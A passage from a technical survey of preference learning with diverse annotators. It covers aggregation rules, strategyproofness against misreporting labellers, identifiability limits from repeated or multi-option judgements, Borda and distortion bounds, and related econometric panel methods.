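Taking the N-th root of the product removes this explosion but makes the result very sensitive to any one annotator's reward near zero. Suppose each annotator's rewards are measured from their worst answer. The reward for b is ½ for everyone, and the reward for a is 1 for everyone except annotator 1, for whom it is either 0 or 0.02. With 100 annotators, the root for a is 0 in the first case and 0.02^(1/100) ≈ 0.96 in the second. Even 10,000 labels from annotator 1 cannot reliably separate the cases, and the worst-case loss is still about 0.12. A useful guarantee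 for the root needs every reward to stay above some positive level. The later version adds a fixed constant to all rewards, which can ensure this.

The three rules also need different data. In the 2024 version, the Nash and worst-off rules measure each party's reward from that party's worst answer. Where each party's zero lies then no longer matters, but the method must estimate how bad the worst answer is. The coverage number therefore depends on how well the data cover the best policy, each party's truly worst answers, and the answers that look worst under the pessimistic estimates. For the sum, the data need to cover only the best policy. Under all three rules, the coverage number is the largest of the parties' individual values, so poor coverage of the relevant answers in one party's pairs weakens the guarantee for the whole panel.

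Zhong and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the Nash rule. The 2024 version gives a bound of a constant times N·Λ·√(k/N_p), using parties who all have the same rewards. Because the parties agree, their independent labels can be pooled, as with the average. The later version, *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, states a bound of order Λ√(k/N_p), without the factor N. Its appendix prevents pooling by making the parties' datasets "perfectly coupled", so that every party has a copy of the same labels.

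This makes the two requirements compatible, because the parties agree on the best answer and a hundred copies of one dataset contain no more information than one. But it describes a single annotator counted a hundred times. People with the same tastes would have to make the same mistakes on the same pairs, whereas the usual model treats each person's choice as an independent random event. With independent choices, the average would go back to Λ√(k/(N·N_p)).

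### Annotators who misreport

All the bounds so far assume that people label honestly. Someone who knows how the developer combines rewards may be able to move the result closer to their own view by exaggerating, and if the developer takes the minimum, adding annotators doesn't prevent this. In an example from Park and colleagues, annotators report probabilities for two answers instead of choosing one. All but one report 0.2 and 0.8, and the last person's true view is 0.6 and 0.4. If everyone reports honestly, taking the smallest probability for each answer and rescaling gives 1/3 and 2/3. If the last person reports 13/15 and 2/15 instead, the result is exactly their true view, 0.6 and 0.4. The calculation is the same for any number of other annotators.

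Annotators can also manipulate averaging. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two features. Annotator 1 cares only about feature 1 and annotator 2 only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Answer a has features (½, ½) and answer b has (¾, 0). If both annotators are honest, a has the higher average reward, ½ against ⅜. If annotator 1 labels as if feature 2 had a weight of −1, the method picks b, which raises annotator 1's reward from ½ to ¾ and lowers annotator 2's from ½ to 0. The lie would be hard to spot, since annotator 1 need only choose b over a 68% of the time instead of 56%.

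A method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by labelling according to false rewards, whatever the others do. Theorem 3.5 of Kleine Buening and colleagues shows what this costs. For the average reward, every strategyproof method has a worst-case expected loss of at least

(N − 1)/N,

on a scale where the best possible average is about 1. It is ½ for two annotators and 0.99 for 100. N_p doesn't appear, so the bound holds even if the developer knows every reported reward exactly. Their corollary puts the same result as a ratio: in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/N of the best average reward.

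The proof turns the method into a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem implies that a strategyproof rule either always follows one fixed voter, the dictator, or only chooses between two fixed options. Suppose the dictator's favourite answer is worth 1 to the dictator and 0 to everyone else, while another answer is worth almost 1 to everyone. The rule picks the favourite, which has an average value of 1/N across the N voters. If the rule instead chooses between two fixed options, both may be worth almost nothing to anyone.

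Drawing the dictator at random doesn't help. If each annotator has a different favourite of this kind, the average is still 1/N whoever is drawn.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the bound by allowing a small incentive to lie and restricting the problem. Their method estimates each annotator's weights, takes the median across annotators for each feature, and chooses a policy pessimistically. It requires that policies can adjust the average value of each feature independently of the others. The most an annotator can gain by lying is then of order √(d/N_p), times a number that measures how well that annotator's pairs cover all policies. Covering only the best policy isn't enough, because a lie could lead to any of them. If everyone is honest, the loss is of order

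√(d/N) + N·√(d/N_p),

up to logarithms and a coverage number that multiplies the second term.

The term √(d/N) is the gap between the median and the average. It shrinks only if the two are equal in the population. If 60% of people give a feature a weight of 0 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.4, and recruiting more people won't close the gap.

The other term grows with N, so at a fixed N_p, adding annotators eventually weakens the guarantee. With 10,000 pairs per annotator, and the constants and coverage number set to 1, the sum is smallest at about 14 annotators. Halving this minimum takes 64 times as many pairs from each annotator. The factor N is probably too pessimistic, because a median can't move by more than the largest individual error. If all annotators judge the same pairs and the features are uncorrelated across those pairs, bounding the error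 one feature at a time replaces N with √d.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also remark, without a full proof, that a construction like that of Zhu and colleagues shows every method in their setting has a loss of at least order √(d/N_p). Kleine Buening and colleagues target the average over annotators, so the objection to Theorem 4.2 applies to this bound too. With independent labels, the construction gives a lower bound of order √(d/(N·N_p)).

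Payments can also give annotators a reason to report honestly. Park and colleagues charge each annotator for the harm their report does to the others, measured by how much further it moves the combined opinion from what the others reported. Honest reporting is then every annotator's best strategy, and the combined opinion is the one with the smallest total distance from the annotators' true views. The bound of (N − 1)/N doesn't apply, because it concerns methods that can influence annotators only through the policy. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose such charges through taxes, or a company through its payments to labellers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment schemes often impractical.

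## One or two comparisons per annotator: when no number of annotators is enough

Suppose a developer must choose between answers a and b for a large population, and each person judges the pair once. The table describes two possible populations.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong group, 40% of people | favours a by 4 | favours b by 4 |
| Mild group, 60% of people | favours b by 1.53 | favours a by 1.53 |
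| Chance that a random person picks a | 0.4 × 0.982 + 0.6 × 0.179 = 50% | 50% |
| Average reward difference | 0.68 in favour of a | 0.68 in favour of b |

Each label is a fair coin flip in both populations, so the KL divergence between their label distributions is zero however many people the developer asks. Every method therefore risks an expected loss of 0.34, half of 0.68, as in the toy family of two problems when there were no data.

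This happens because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. A preference of 4 is 2.6 times as strong as one of 1.53, but it moves a person's choice probability only 1.5 times as far from one half. The win rate (the share of labels that favour a) therefore undercounts strong preferences. Pooling labels worked in the earlier constructions because the two possible values of each annotator's reward difference were known, and here they are not.

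An annotator who judges 500 prompts once each has N_p = 500. But m, the number of judgements that give information about a single reward difference, is still 1 unless the annotator's rewards on one prompt help predict their rewards on another.

A second judgement of the pair by each person doesn't help. If p stands for a person's chance of picking a, the results of two judgements depend only on the population averages of p and p². Population 2 has 1 − p in place of p, and the average of (1 − p)² is

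1 − 2·(average of p) + (average of p²),

which equals the average of p² because the average of p is ½. In both populations 40.5% of people pick a twice, 40.5% pick b twice and 19% pick each once. If everyone were indifferent, half would pick each once. So two judgements do show that people disagree, but they don't show which side feels more strongly.

A third judgement per person tells the two populations apart. In population 1, 38% of people pick a all three times, against 33% in population 2. The difference is larger among people who waver. In population 1, 22% pick b twice and a once, and only 7% do the reverse, because most people who waver belong to the mild group. In population 2 these two figures are swapped. About 50 people giving three judgements each are enough to tell the populations apart with 95% accuracy. For three judgements per person, or any other fixed number, there are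 other pairs of populations that give identical results, but the loss they can cause shrinks as the number grows.

### Anonymous labels and the average reward

Shirali and colleagues prove an impossibility result for anonymous labels, where nobody can tell which labels came from the same person. Their Proposition 5.1 covers every choice model in which the choice probability varies continuously with the reward difference. If there are at least two answers and two types of annotator, no method can learn to rank the answers by average reward, even if it only has to beat guessing by some fixed margin. This holds even when the number of labels may depend on that margin and on the average rewards.

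The first of three proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number γ, and then adds indifferent people until the original population makes up a share 1/γ of the total. This leaves the average rewards unchanged, so the method may use the same number of labels as before. As γ grows, nearly all of those labels come from indifferent people, and the data approach pure coin flips. The method would then have to find the right ranking from coin flips with better-than-chance probability, whichever ranking is right. With M answers, it would have to choose each of the M! possible rankings with probability above 1/M!, which is impossible because those probabilities would add up to more than 1.

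This argument is valid, but it doesn't depend on anonymity. A method that knew who gave each label, and could question each person for hours, would fail in the same way, because a fixed number of annotators would almost never include anyone from the vanishing group. The argument does require rewards without an upper limit, because γ can't grow indefinitely if rewards stay between −R_max and R_max.

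Their third proof does depend on anonymity and works with bounded rewards. Suppose half the population picks a special answer over any other with probability ⅔ + τ, and the other half with probability ⅔ − τ. The overall win rate is ⅔ for every τ, but the special answer's average reward advantage rises from 0.69 at τ = 0 to 1.41 at τ = 0.3. Shirali and colleagues combine such groups, with the roles of the answers shuffled, to build a population in which every pair splits 50–50 and one answer still has the highest average reward. The mirrored populations above do the same with two answers and two types.

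Shirali and colleagues credit an earlier version of this result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), who considered a case with two answers and two types of people. Each person always picks the answer they value more, so a 51% majority with a slight preference outvotes a 49% minority with a strong one, and asking the same person again reveals nothing new. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) extended the result to Bradley–Terry choices, where asking the same person again does help.

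A better estimator can't overcome these limits. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues is meant to correct the standard approach, which gives strong preferences too little influence. With one label per person, it can recover the average only under an assumption that rules out populations like the two in the table. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) makes the same point about other distinctions. Someone who finds two answers incomparable but has to choose anyway produces a label that looks like any other, and only collecting different data, such as by letting people abstain, can distinguish the cases.

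### What pooled training learns instead

With enough labels, standard RLHF and DPO rank answers by their Borda count, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers an answer to another drawn at random from those in the dataset. At the best-fitting single reward r, each answer's predicted win rate against the sampled alternatives equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda count. The predicted win rate increases with r, so a higher Borda count means a higher fitted reward. This result also goes back to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

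For a single annotator, the Borda ranking agrees with the reward ranking. For a mixed population it can depend on which answers the developer happened to sample. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types:

| | Type A | Type B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Answer b | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Answer c | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Answer b has the highest average and beats a head to head, with 50.2% of the labels. But a beats c 57% of the time, while b beats c only 52% of the time, so more comparisons with c favor a. If a and b are equally common in the dataset, b has the higher Borda count when c makes up 2% of the sampled answers, and a has the higher count when c makes up 4%. The switch comes at about 3.7%, however much data is collected.

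In this example, b leads by 0.001 at 2%, and a leads by 0.0002 at 4%. These margins are so small that, with a realistic number of labels, chance would determine the order. But if the three answers are equally common, a leads by 0.017, which a few thousand labels per pair would be enough to detect.

Shirali and colleagues also checked how often this could matter for real opinions. They estimated rewards for groups of respondents from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew surveys and varied how often each option was sampled. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top option for 136. In half of the 306 cases, moving 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

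### A correction from two labels by the same person

DPO goes wrong on mixed populations because it treats the win rate as if it were the logistic function of the average reward difference. Let x be that average and V the variance of the reward difference across people. A Taylor expansion gives

win rate ≈ σ(x) + ½·σ″(x)·V.

DPO uses only the first term. Shirali and colleagues add the second, which requires an estimate of V. They prove that no method that minimises a sum of losses over individual anonymous labels can estimate V consistently. Pairs of labels from the same person make this possible. If W is an answer's win rate and T is the chance that a random person picks that answer both times, then T − W² is the variance of people's choice probabilities, and dividing it by σ′(x)² approximates V.

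In a simulation with three types of annotator and 40 possible answers arranged in a circle, the average reward was highest at the favourite answers of two of the types. DPO ranked compromises between these two answers above the answers themselves. The corrected version ranked the two favourites highest, and it did better still when the correction was stronger than the one given by the formula, which suggests that the terms left out of the expansion matter.

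The correction can't help with the mirrored populations, since two judgements per person have the same distribution in both, so it still risks a loss of 0.34 there. It can also fail when a small group has an extreme view. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, 90% of people favour an answer by 0.5 and 10% find it offensive, disliking it by 10.5. The average preference is −0.6, but the answer wins 56% of its comparisons, so DPO estimates an advantage of 0.24. Putting the exact variance of the choice probabilities into the corrected formula, and taking the solution nearest to DPO's, gives 0.28, which is even further from the true average.

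This is typical when only two answers are compared. Since σ″(x) = −2·(σ(x) − ½)·σ′(x), the corrected formula becomes

W − ½ = (σ(x) − ½)·(1 − (T − W²)/σ′(x)).

As long as the last bracket is positive, x has the same sign as W − ½, so the correction makes the estimated preference larger without reversing it. With three or more answers, a change in size alone can alter the ranking, as it did in the simulation.

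### When every type labels every pair

In the most favorable setting that Shirali and colleagues consider, there is a known list of equally common annotator types, and one person of each type labels every pair. DPO-style training can then find the best policy for the average reward, but only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree.

The method works because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that all types pick a divided by the probability that all pick b is exp(x₁ + … + x_U), where xᵢ is type i's reward difference between a and b. Among unanimous pairs, a therefore wins with probability σ(U·x), where x is the average difference. This is the same probability as for a single annotator whose reward is the sum of all the types' rewards.

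Population 1 can be treated as five types, two of which favour a by 4 and three of which favour b by 1.53. All five agree on only about one pair in 176. When they do, they pick a 97% of the time, whereas in population 2 they pick b 97% of the time. Unanimous answers are therefore a very clear signal, but they are rare and become rarer with more types.

This waste is unavoidable for some methods (Theorem 6.2). With more than three types and Bradley–Terry choices, any loss function that always leads to the best policy must ignore pairs with disagreement. The theorem covers loss functions that add up one term per labelled pair and depend on the prompt and answers only through the trained and starting policies. It doesn't cover methods that first estimate a separate reward for each type and then average the rewards, which can use all the labels but require training and storing a model for each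 type.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Agreement with the average reward on test pairs rose from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. They kept the training set the same size by drawing new labels for each pair until the three types agreed. With real annotators, this would require extra labels, which the comparison doesn't account for.

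### How large the loss can be

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give a lower bound on what one group loses when a developer fits a single reward to everyone's labels. Their "alignment gap" is the difference, measured by the group's own reward minus a KL penalty, between a policy trained for that group alone and the policy trained on pooled labels. Theorem 1 puts it at no less than a constant times

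h·(1 − q),

where q is the group's share of the population and h measures how distinctive its choices are. To compute h, take some other group as a reference. Then h is this group's distance from the reference minus the largest distance of any remaining group, where distance means the total variation between their choice probabilities. Small, unusual groups have the largest bound. The number of labels doesn't appear, since the theorem assumes unlimited data.

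This gap arises mostly because everyone shares one policy. Suppose two equal groups favour opposite answers by 1 unit of reward, the KL penalty has weight 1, and the starting policy gives each answer half the time. The pooled labels split evenly, so the trained policy stays at 50–50. Each group would gain 0.12 from a policy of its own, but 50–50 is the best shared policy for the average reward, so the gap in this example is not a learning error.

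The same example casts doubt on the form of the bound. If the groups favour their answers by a small amount t instead of 1, h is about t/2 and the gap is about t²/8. The gap shrinks like h², so a bound proportional to h fails for small disagreements if the other constants stay fixed. The argument also requires a single Bradley–Terry reward that reproduces the pooled win rates, and Shirali and colleagues prove that some mixtures have win rates that no such reward can reproduce.

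Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the learned policy with the best shared policy. Their measure, distortion, is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the learned policy, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited annotators. A ratio needs a fixed zero, so they let every person's rewards run from 0 to a maximum, which corresponds to D here. With one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

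D / (4·σ(D) − 2).

For large D, this is about D/2. In the proof, a small minority values one special answer at D and every other answer at 0. The majority values the special answer at 0 and the others at a tiny positive amount. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every pair splits 50–50, so a method can do no better than guess at random which answer is special.

The table compares this bound with the absolute loss from mirrored populations. For each D, the strong group has a preference of D, and the mild group has the preference that maximizes the loss.

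| D | Loss every method risks, two answers | Distortion no method can beat | Upper bound on distortion for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

At D = 1 the problem is minor. A majority vote among people who all agree has a worst-case loss of 0.01 with about 1,200 labels, so sampling error matters more when there are fewer labels than that. At D = 5 the loss is 0.53, which is far larger than any sampling error a developer is likely to face.

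The ratio can be large even when the absolute loss is small. At D = 5, the population behind the distortion bound might have a minority of 2.5% who value the special answer at 5, while everyone else values the other answers at 0.05. The average value is then 0.124 for the special answer and 0.049 for the others. The ratio is 2.53, but picking the wrong answer lowers the average value by only 0.075.

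A method called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible distortion. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other permitted policy. The proof uses straight lines to bound the logistic curve. For rewards x and y between 0 and D,

σ(x − y) − ½ ≤ x/4 − y·(σ(D) − ½)/D.

Averaging over people turns x and y into the average rewards of the NLHF policy and the best policy. The left side is then at least zero, because NLHF wins at least half the time, and rearranging gives the bound. The proof for Borda count uses this step twice, which squares the factor. Gölz and colleagues also show that Borda's distortion grows at least as fast as D, which is about twice NLHF's distortion when D is large.

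With a KL limit on how far the policy may move, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially in D. In the example that shows this, most labels compare answers a and b with a third answer c, which the starting model almost never gives. The fitted reward matches the comparisons with c at the expense of the one between a and b, but under the KL limit the policy can choose only between a and b. If the developer can also choose which answers to pair, the distortion has no upper limit. NLHF's guarantee stays the same in all these cases. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena, now LM Arena, ranks models with the same kind of single-reward fit.

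With two or more comparisons per person, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound covers only methods that give an answer a probability of at most 1/M, out of M answers, if it loses the majority vote against every other. The Borda rule and NLHF both qualify. They leave open what a more elaborate method could do by considering each person's choices jointly.

The mirrored populations partly settle this. Suppose there are ten answers. People compare one special answer with each of the others as they compared a with b, and the other nine are tied with one another. With one comparison per person, a method can't find the special answer and risks a loss of 0.68 × 0.9 = 0.62. With two comparisons per person, a method can find it, because people who pick the special answer once tend to pick it again. But the method still can't tell whether that answer is the best or the worst of the ten, so every method risks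 a loss of 0.34, including those that Gölz and colleagues' condition excludes.

### Asking people to pick from three answers

A developer who can ask each person only one question can learn more by showing three answers instead of two. In the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three answers, a person picks each answer with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward.

Suppose everyone in the mirrored populations sees a, b and a third answer that each person values as much as b. Someone who favours a by x picks a with probability eˣ/(eˣ + 2), which is σ(x − log 2). This shift of log 2 along the logistic curve means the strong and mild groups no longer cancel. The share of people who pick a is now 44.5% in population 1 and 42.2% in population 2. Telling the populations apart with 95% accuracy takes about 5,000 people, compared with about 50 if each person judges the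 original pair three times.

Lemma 4.1 of *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives the general result for rewards that are linear in known features: single binary choices don't identify how people's weights on those features are distributed. If half the population has weights θ and the other half −θ, every pair splits evenly, whatever θ is. Unlike the mirrored populations, this example doesn't show that the average reward is hidden, because the average weight is always zero.

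Their Theorem 4.2, which restates a 2012 result by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, says that one choice per person from three or more answers does identify the whole distribution, and so the average. It has these conditions:

- The distribution of weights has moments that don't grow too fast, which holds for normal, uniform and exponential distributions.
- The features of each answer vary freely in every direction around zero.
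- The answers a person sees are unrelated to that person's weights.
- There are infinitely many people.

The theorem doesn't give the number of people needed in practice, and it relies on the choice formula being exactly right. Real people may treat two nearly identical answers as one option. In the example, a would then keep its 50% in both populations, so the third answer would not help tell them apart.

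*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a model in which the rewards of different answers are correlated. Pairwise choices do not provide enough information to recover the average rewards and their correlations, but choices of the best of three answers do.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated annotators who had one of three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice between short phrases describing behaviour. A method that sorts annotators into types and trains a policy for each had the following accuracy in predicting choices:

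| Training data | Personality 1 | Personality 2, the opposite of 1 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One choice from three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Many choices, with the types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third phrase helped with the two opposite personalities, which binary choices can't separate, but slightly reduced accuracy on the third personality. Most of the performance gap relative to knowing the types remained.

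Chidambaram and colleagues also point out that binary choices are enough if each person makes many of them. If there are d features and the pairs a person judges differ in d independent directions of feature space, that person's choice probabilities on those pairs determine all d weights. But one label per pair gives only a rough estimate of each probability, so each person must give more than d labels.

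## How many repeated comparisons make the average reward learnable

The mirrored populations give identical data when each person judges the pair once or twice, but not when each person judges it three times. This is one case of a general rule about moments, which also gives the remaining loss for any number of judgements per person.

### What m judgements can reveal

Suppose each person judges one pair m times, independently. If a person's reward difference is x, the chance of picking a is p = σ(x), and the chance of picking a exactly w times is

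(m choose w) · p^w · (1 − p)^(m−w).

This is a polynomial in p of degree m. With unlimited annotators, a developer learns its population average for every w. Those averages determine the first m moments of p, meaning the averages of p, p², …, p^m, and contain no other information about the population. The developer wants the average of x, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). The log-odds is not a polynomial in p, so the moments determine its average only approximately.

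Let E_m be the largest error of the best degree-m polynomial fit to the log-odds on the interval from σ(−D) to σ(D). The largest possible difference in average reward between two populations with the same first m moments is exactly 2·E_m. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) states this duality for any continuous function, and *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) gives a short proof.

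The upper limit holds because a degree-m polynomial has the same average in both populations. The two average log-odds can therefore differ only through the error of the fit, which is at most E_m in each population.

The limit can be reached because, by a theorem of Chebyshev, the error of the best fit alternates between +E_m and −E_m at m + 2 or more points. There are weights on m + 2 such points that alternate in sign and give every polynomial of degree m or less a weighted sum of zero. One population gets the positive weights, and the other gets the negative weights with their signs reversed. Once each set is rescaled to sum to 1, the two populations have the same first m moments. The error is +E_m at every point in one population and −E_m at every point in the other, so their average rewards differ by 2·E_m.

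Swapping p for 1 − p only changes the sign of the log-odds, so the two populations can be mirror images with average rewards of +E_m and −E_m. Every method then risks a loss of E_m/2, however many people the developer asks. Aiyer and Shao base their lower bound on the same construction.

Because of the symmetry, the best fit contains only odd powers of p − ½. The best polynomial of degree 2 is therefore the same as the best of degree 1, and the best of degree 4 is the same as the best of degree 3, so adding a second or fourth judgement does not improve the worst case.

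### How fast the ambiguity shrinks

How well polynomials fit a function depends on how far the function extends smoothly into the complex plane. Bernstein proved in 1912 that if a function has such an extension, the error falls geometrically as the polynomial's degree rises. *Fast computation and theoretical guarantees for the NPMLE in exponential family mixtures* (2026) restates the theorem with an explicit constant. The log-odds is smooth except at p = 0 and p = 1. As D grows, the interval gets closer to those points, and the error falls more slowly with degree.

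For the log-odds, one can write out the whole series. Let t = (2p − 1)/tanh(D/2), which runs from −1 to 1, and let r = tanh(D/4). Then

x = 4·( r·T₁(t) + r³·T₃(t)/3 + r⁵·T₅(t)/5 + … ),

where T_k is the Chebyshev polynomial defined by T_k(cos θ) = cos(kθ). Stopping at an odd degree m leaves an error of at most 4·r^(m+2)/((m + 2)(1 − r²)). No polynomial of that degree can have an error below 2.8·r^(m+2)/(m + 2), because the omitted terms are orthogonal to all lower ones. Apart from the factor 1/(m + 2), the ambiguity therefore shrinks like tanh(D/4)^m. Aiyer and Shao's bound has the same form, with their parameter β in place of D.

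The table gives the number of judgements at which r^m reaches 0.01, along with losses calculated from the best polynomials themselves.

| D | Loss with 1 or 2 judgements | Loss with 3 or 4 | m at which r^m = 0.01 | m at which the loss is at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0004 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.009 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 17 | 11 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 126 | about 75 |

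For large D, −log tanh(D/4) is close to 2·e^(−D/2), so r^m reaches 0.01 at about m = 2.3·e^(D/2). The last column grows at the same rate. Both grow more slowly than the e^D labels needed to measure a single strong preference, because the developer needs only the population's average and can pool people's results.

Aiyer and Shao show that a method needs on the order of log(1/ε) repeats to rank answers whose average rewards differ by at least ε, and that their methods achieve this bound. The theorem treats D as fixed, so the bound omits the factor e^(D/2), which matters more than the logarithm when D is large. Reducing ε by a factor of 10 adds about 8 judgements at D = 4 and 63 at D = 8.

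### Turning repeated choices into a score

A natural method estimates each person's reward difference by maximum likelihood and averages the estimates. Aiyer and Shao show that this method needs on the order of 1/ε² repeats instead of log(1/ε). In their example, about a third of people favour a by the full range D and the rest favour b by half as much. The method caps its estimates at D, the known range, so it can only underestimate the first group's difference. This creates a bias of order 1/√m that averaging over more people doesn't remove.

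A better approach gives each possible number of wins a score whose expected value is a good polynomial fit to the log-odds. For D = 4 and m = 3, the best cubic gives these scores:

| Times the person picks a | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4.1 | −2.8 | 2.8 | −4.1 |

An annotator who picks a twice and b once counts *against* a. This is right for the average, even though it looks wrong for the individual. The win rate overcounts mild preferences, and people who waver tend to have them. The average score is never more than 0.25 from the average reward difference. In the first mirrored population, the average score is 0.62 and the average reward difference is 0.68.

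Aiyer and Shao propose a simpler score. If a person picks a in w of m judgements, the score is H_w − H_(m−w), where H_k = 1 + ½ + … + 1/k. Its expected value is

(p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + … + (p^m − q^m)/m, with q = 1 − p,

which is the start of a series for the log-odds. The scores stay small, so chance errors average out quickly, but the bias shrinks only like σ(D)^m. For large D, that requires about e^D repeats instead of e^(D/2). The factor σ(D)^m reaches 0.01 at 254 judgements for D = 4 and at about 13,700 for D = 8, compared with 17 and 126 for the best polynomial. With three judgements each, this score averages only 0.02 in the first mirrored population. At D = 4, it takes about 50 judgements per person to match the accuracy of the cubic. Both methods count as "order log(1/ε)" in the theorem because D is fixed there.

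Their third method varies the number of questions at random. It uses the same series, estimating p^k by whether the person picks a in all of the first k judgements. Every term after a person's first change of answer is zero, so the developer can stop there, although Aiyer and Shao remark that the full series would take infinitely many comparisons. If the person gave the same answer L times before changing, the score is H_L, with a plus sign if that answer was a and a minus sign if it was b. This score is unbiased, but it can require many questions. A person with a reward difference of 4 answers about 56 on average, while a person with a difference of 1.53 answers about 6.

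To ask fewer questions, Aiyer and Shao stop questioning each person at a random point and give more weight to the terms from people who continue. In their simulations with five models to rank and rewards between 0 and 1, the average number of comparisons per person and task stayed between 1 and 2.24 as the smallest gap in average reward fell from 0.06 to 0.002. They prove that this average is bounded by a constant, but the constant depends on D. Without a cap on the number of questions, the variance is finite only if the chance of planning another question is at least σ(D), and then the planned number averages at least 1 + e^D.

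### A finite number of annotators

So far we have assumed an unlimited number of annotators. With only N annotators, the average score also has a sampling error. For the cubic in the first mirrored population, the standard error is about 0.12 with 1,000 annotators and 0.04 with 10,000. Higher-degree polynomials reduce the bias, but their scores can be much larger. One such method, whose scores Aiyer and Shao bound by a constant times 5^m, needs on the order of 1/ε^(2+κ) annotators, where κ is positive and depends on D. The method based on H_k uses more repeats to keep the scores smaller, so it needs only 1/ε² annotators, up to logarithms.

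Statisticians have studied a harder version of this problem, in which the aim is to learn the whole distribution of p. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, consider N coins with unknown biases, each flipped m times. They measure error by the earth mover's distance, which is the least total distance one must shift probability to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. Using each coin's observed frequency gives an error of order 1/√m, however many coins there are. Matching the first m moments gives an error of at most

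π/m + a term of order 3^m·m·log(m)/√N.

No method can guarantee an error below 1/(4m), however large N is, again because some different distributions share their first m moments. Tian and colleagues tested the approach by estimating how the chance of leaving late is distributed across 25,156 flights. With 6 or 10 records per flight, the estimate closely matched the distribution they had computed from at least 50 records per flight.

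The second term becomes very large once m exceeds a small multiple of log N. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong et al., 2019) shows that fitting the whole distribution by maximum likelihood avoids this problem. The error is of order 1/m while m is at most a constant times log N. For larger m, up to nearly N^(2/9), it is of order 1/√(m·log N). Both rates are the best possible up to constants. For 100,000 people, log N is about 11.5, so the first rate probably applies to a developer who can ask each person only a few times.

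The upper bounds also apply to the average reward, but they become much weaker. An error in the distribution of p changes the average log-odds by at most that error times the steepest slope of the log-odds, which is 2 + e^D + e^(−D), or 57 at D = 4. Even with unlimited people, the bound π/m then guarantees an error below 0.25 only if each person makes at least about 700 judgements, whereas the cubic score achieves this with three.

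The lower bound of 1/(4m) doesn't apply to the average reward. It holds because the earth mover's distance covers every function of p with a limited slope, including functions with sharp corners, which polynomials fit poorly. The log-odds has no corners inside the allowed interval, so a developer who wants only the average reward can do much better than one who wants to know how many people hold each view. To choose between two answers, the developer needs only enough accuracy to get the sign of the average right.

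### The same problem in econometrics

Economists meet this problem in panel data, which follow many people over a few periods and might record whether each person has a job in each of five years. Each person has their own parameter, so adding people adds parameters. In 1948 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott called these incidental parameters and showed that they can distort estimates of quantities that everyone shares. For example, suppose we measure each of N objects twice, and all the measurements have the same error variance. Maximum likelihood estimates a separate mean for each object, and its estimate of the shared variance converges to half the true value as N grows.

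The logistic formula offers a way around this for some quantities. Suppose a person's log-odds of saying yes in period t are α + β·z_t, where α is personal, β is common to everyone and z_t is an observed circumstance. Among people who say yes exactly once in two periods, the odds that they said it in the second are exp(β·(z₂ − z₁)). Because α cancels, two answers per person are enough to find β. Gary Chamberlain proved in 2010 that with two periods and circumstances that vary within a bounded range, β is identifiable only if the choice formula is logistic. He also proved that even with an unbounded range, the data contain zero statistical information about β under any other formula, which rules out the usual 1/√N accuracy.

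An average effect over the population is harder to learn because α doesn't cancel. *Identification and Estimation of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Logit Models* (Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Laage, 2021) studies how much a small change in a circumstance alters the probability of yes, averaged over people. With T periods, the answers determine T moments, but the effect also depends on moment T + 1. With two periods, for example, it depends on a third moment that the data can only bound, as *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2021) also finds. The range of possible values for the effect is at most 4^(−T) wide if the circumstances in earlier periods shift the log-odds by no more than log 2 relative to the last period. At T = 5, that is about 0.001.

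This result is much better than the one for average rewards because a change in probability is bounded and involves only one moment beyond those observed. The average log-odds involves all the moments, and without a limit on D its ambiguity is infinite for every m. With a limit, the ambiguity shrinks as fast as 4^(−m) only when D is about 1.

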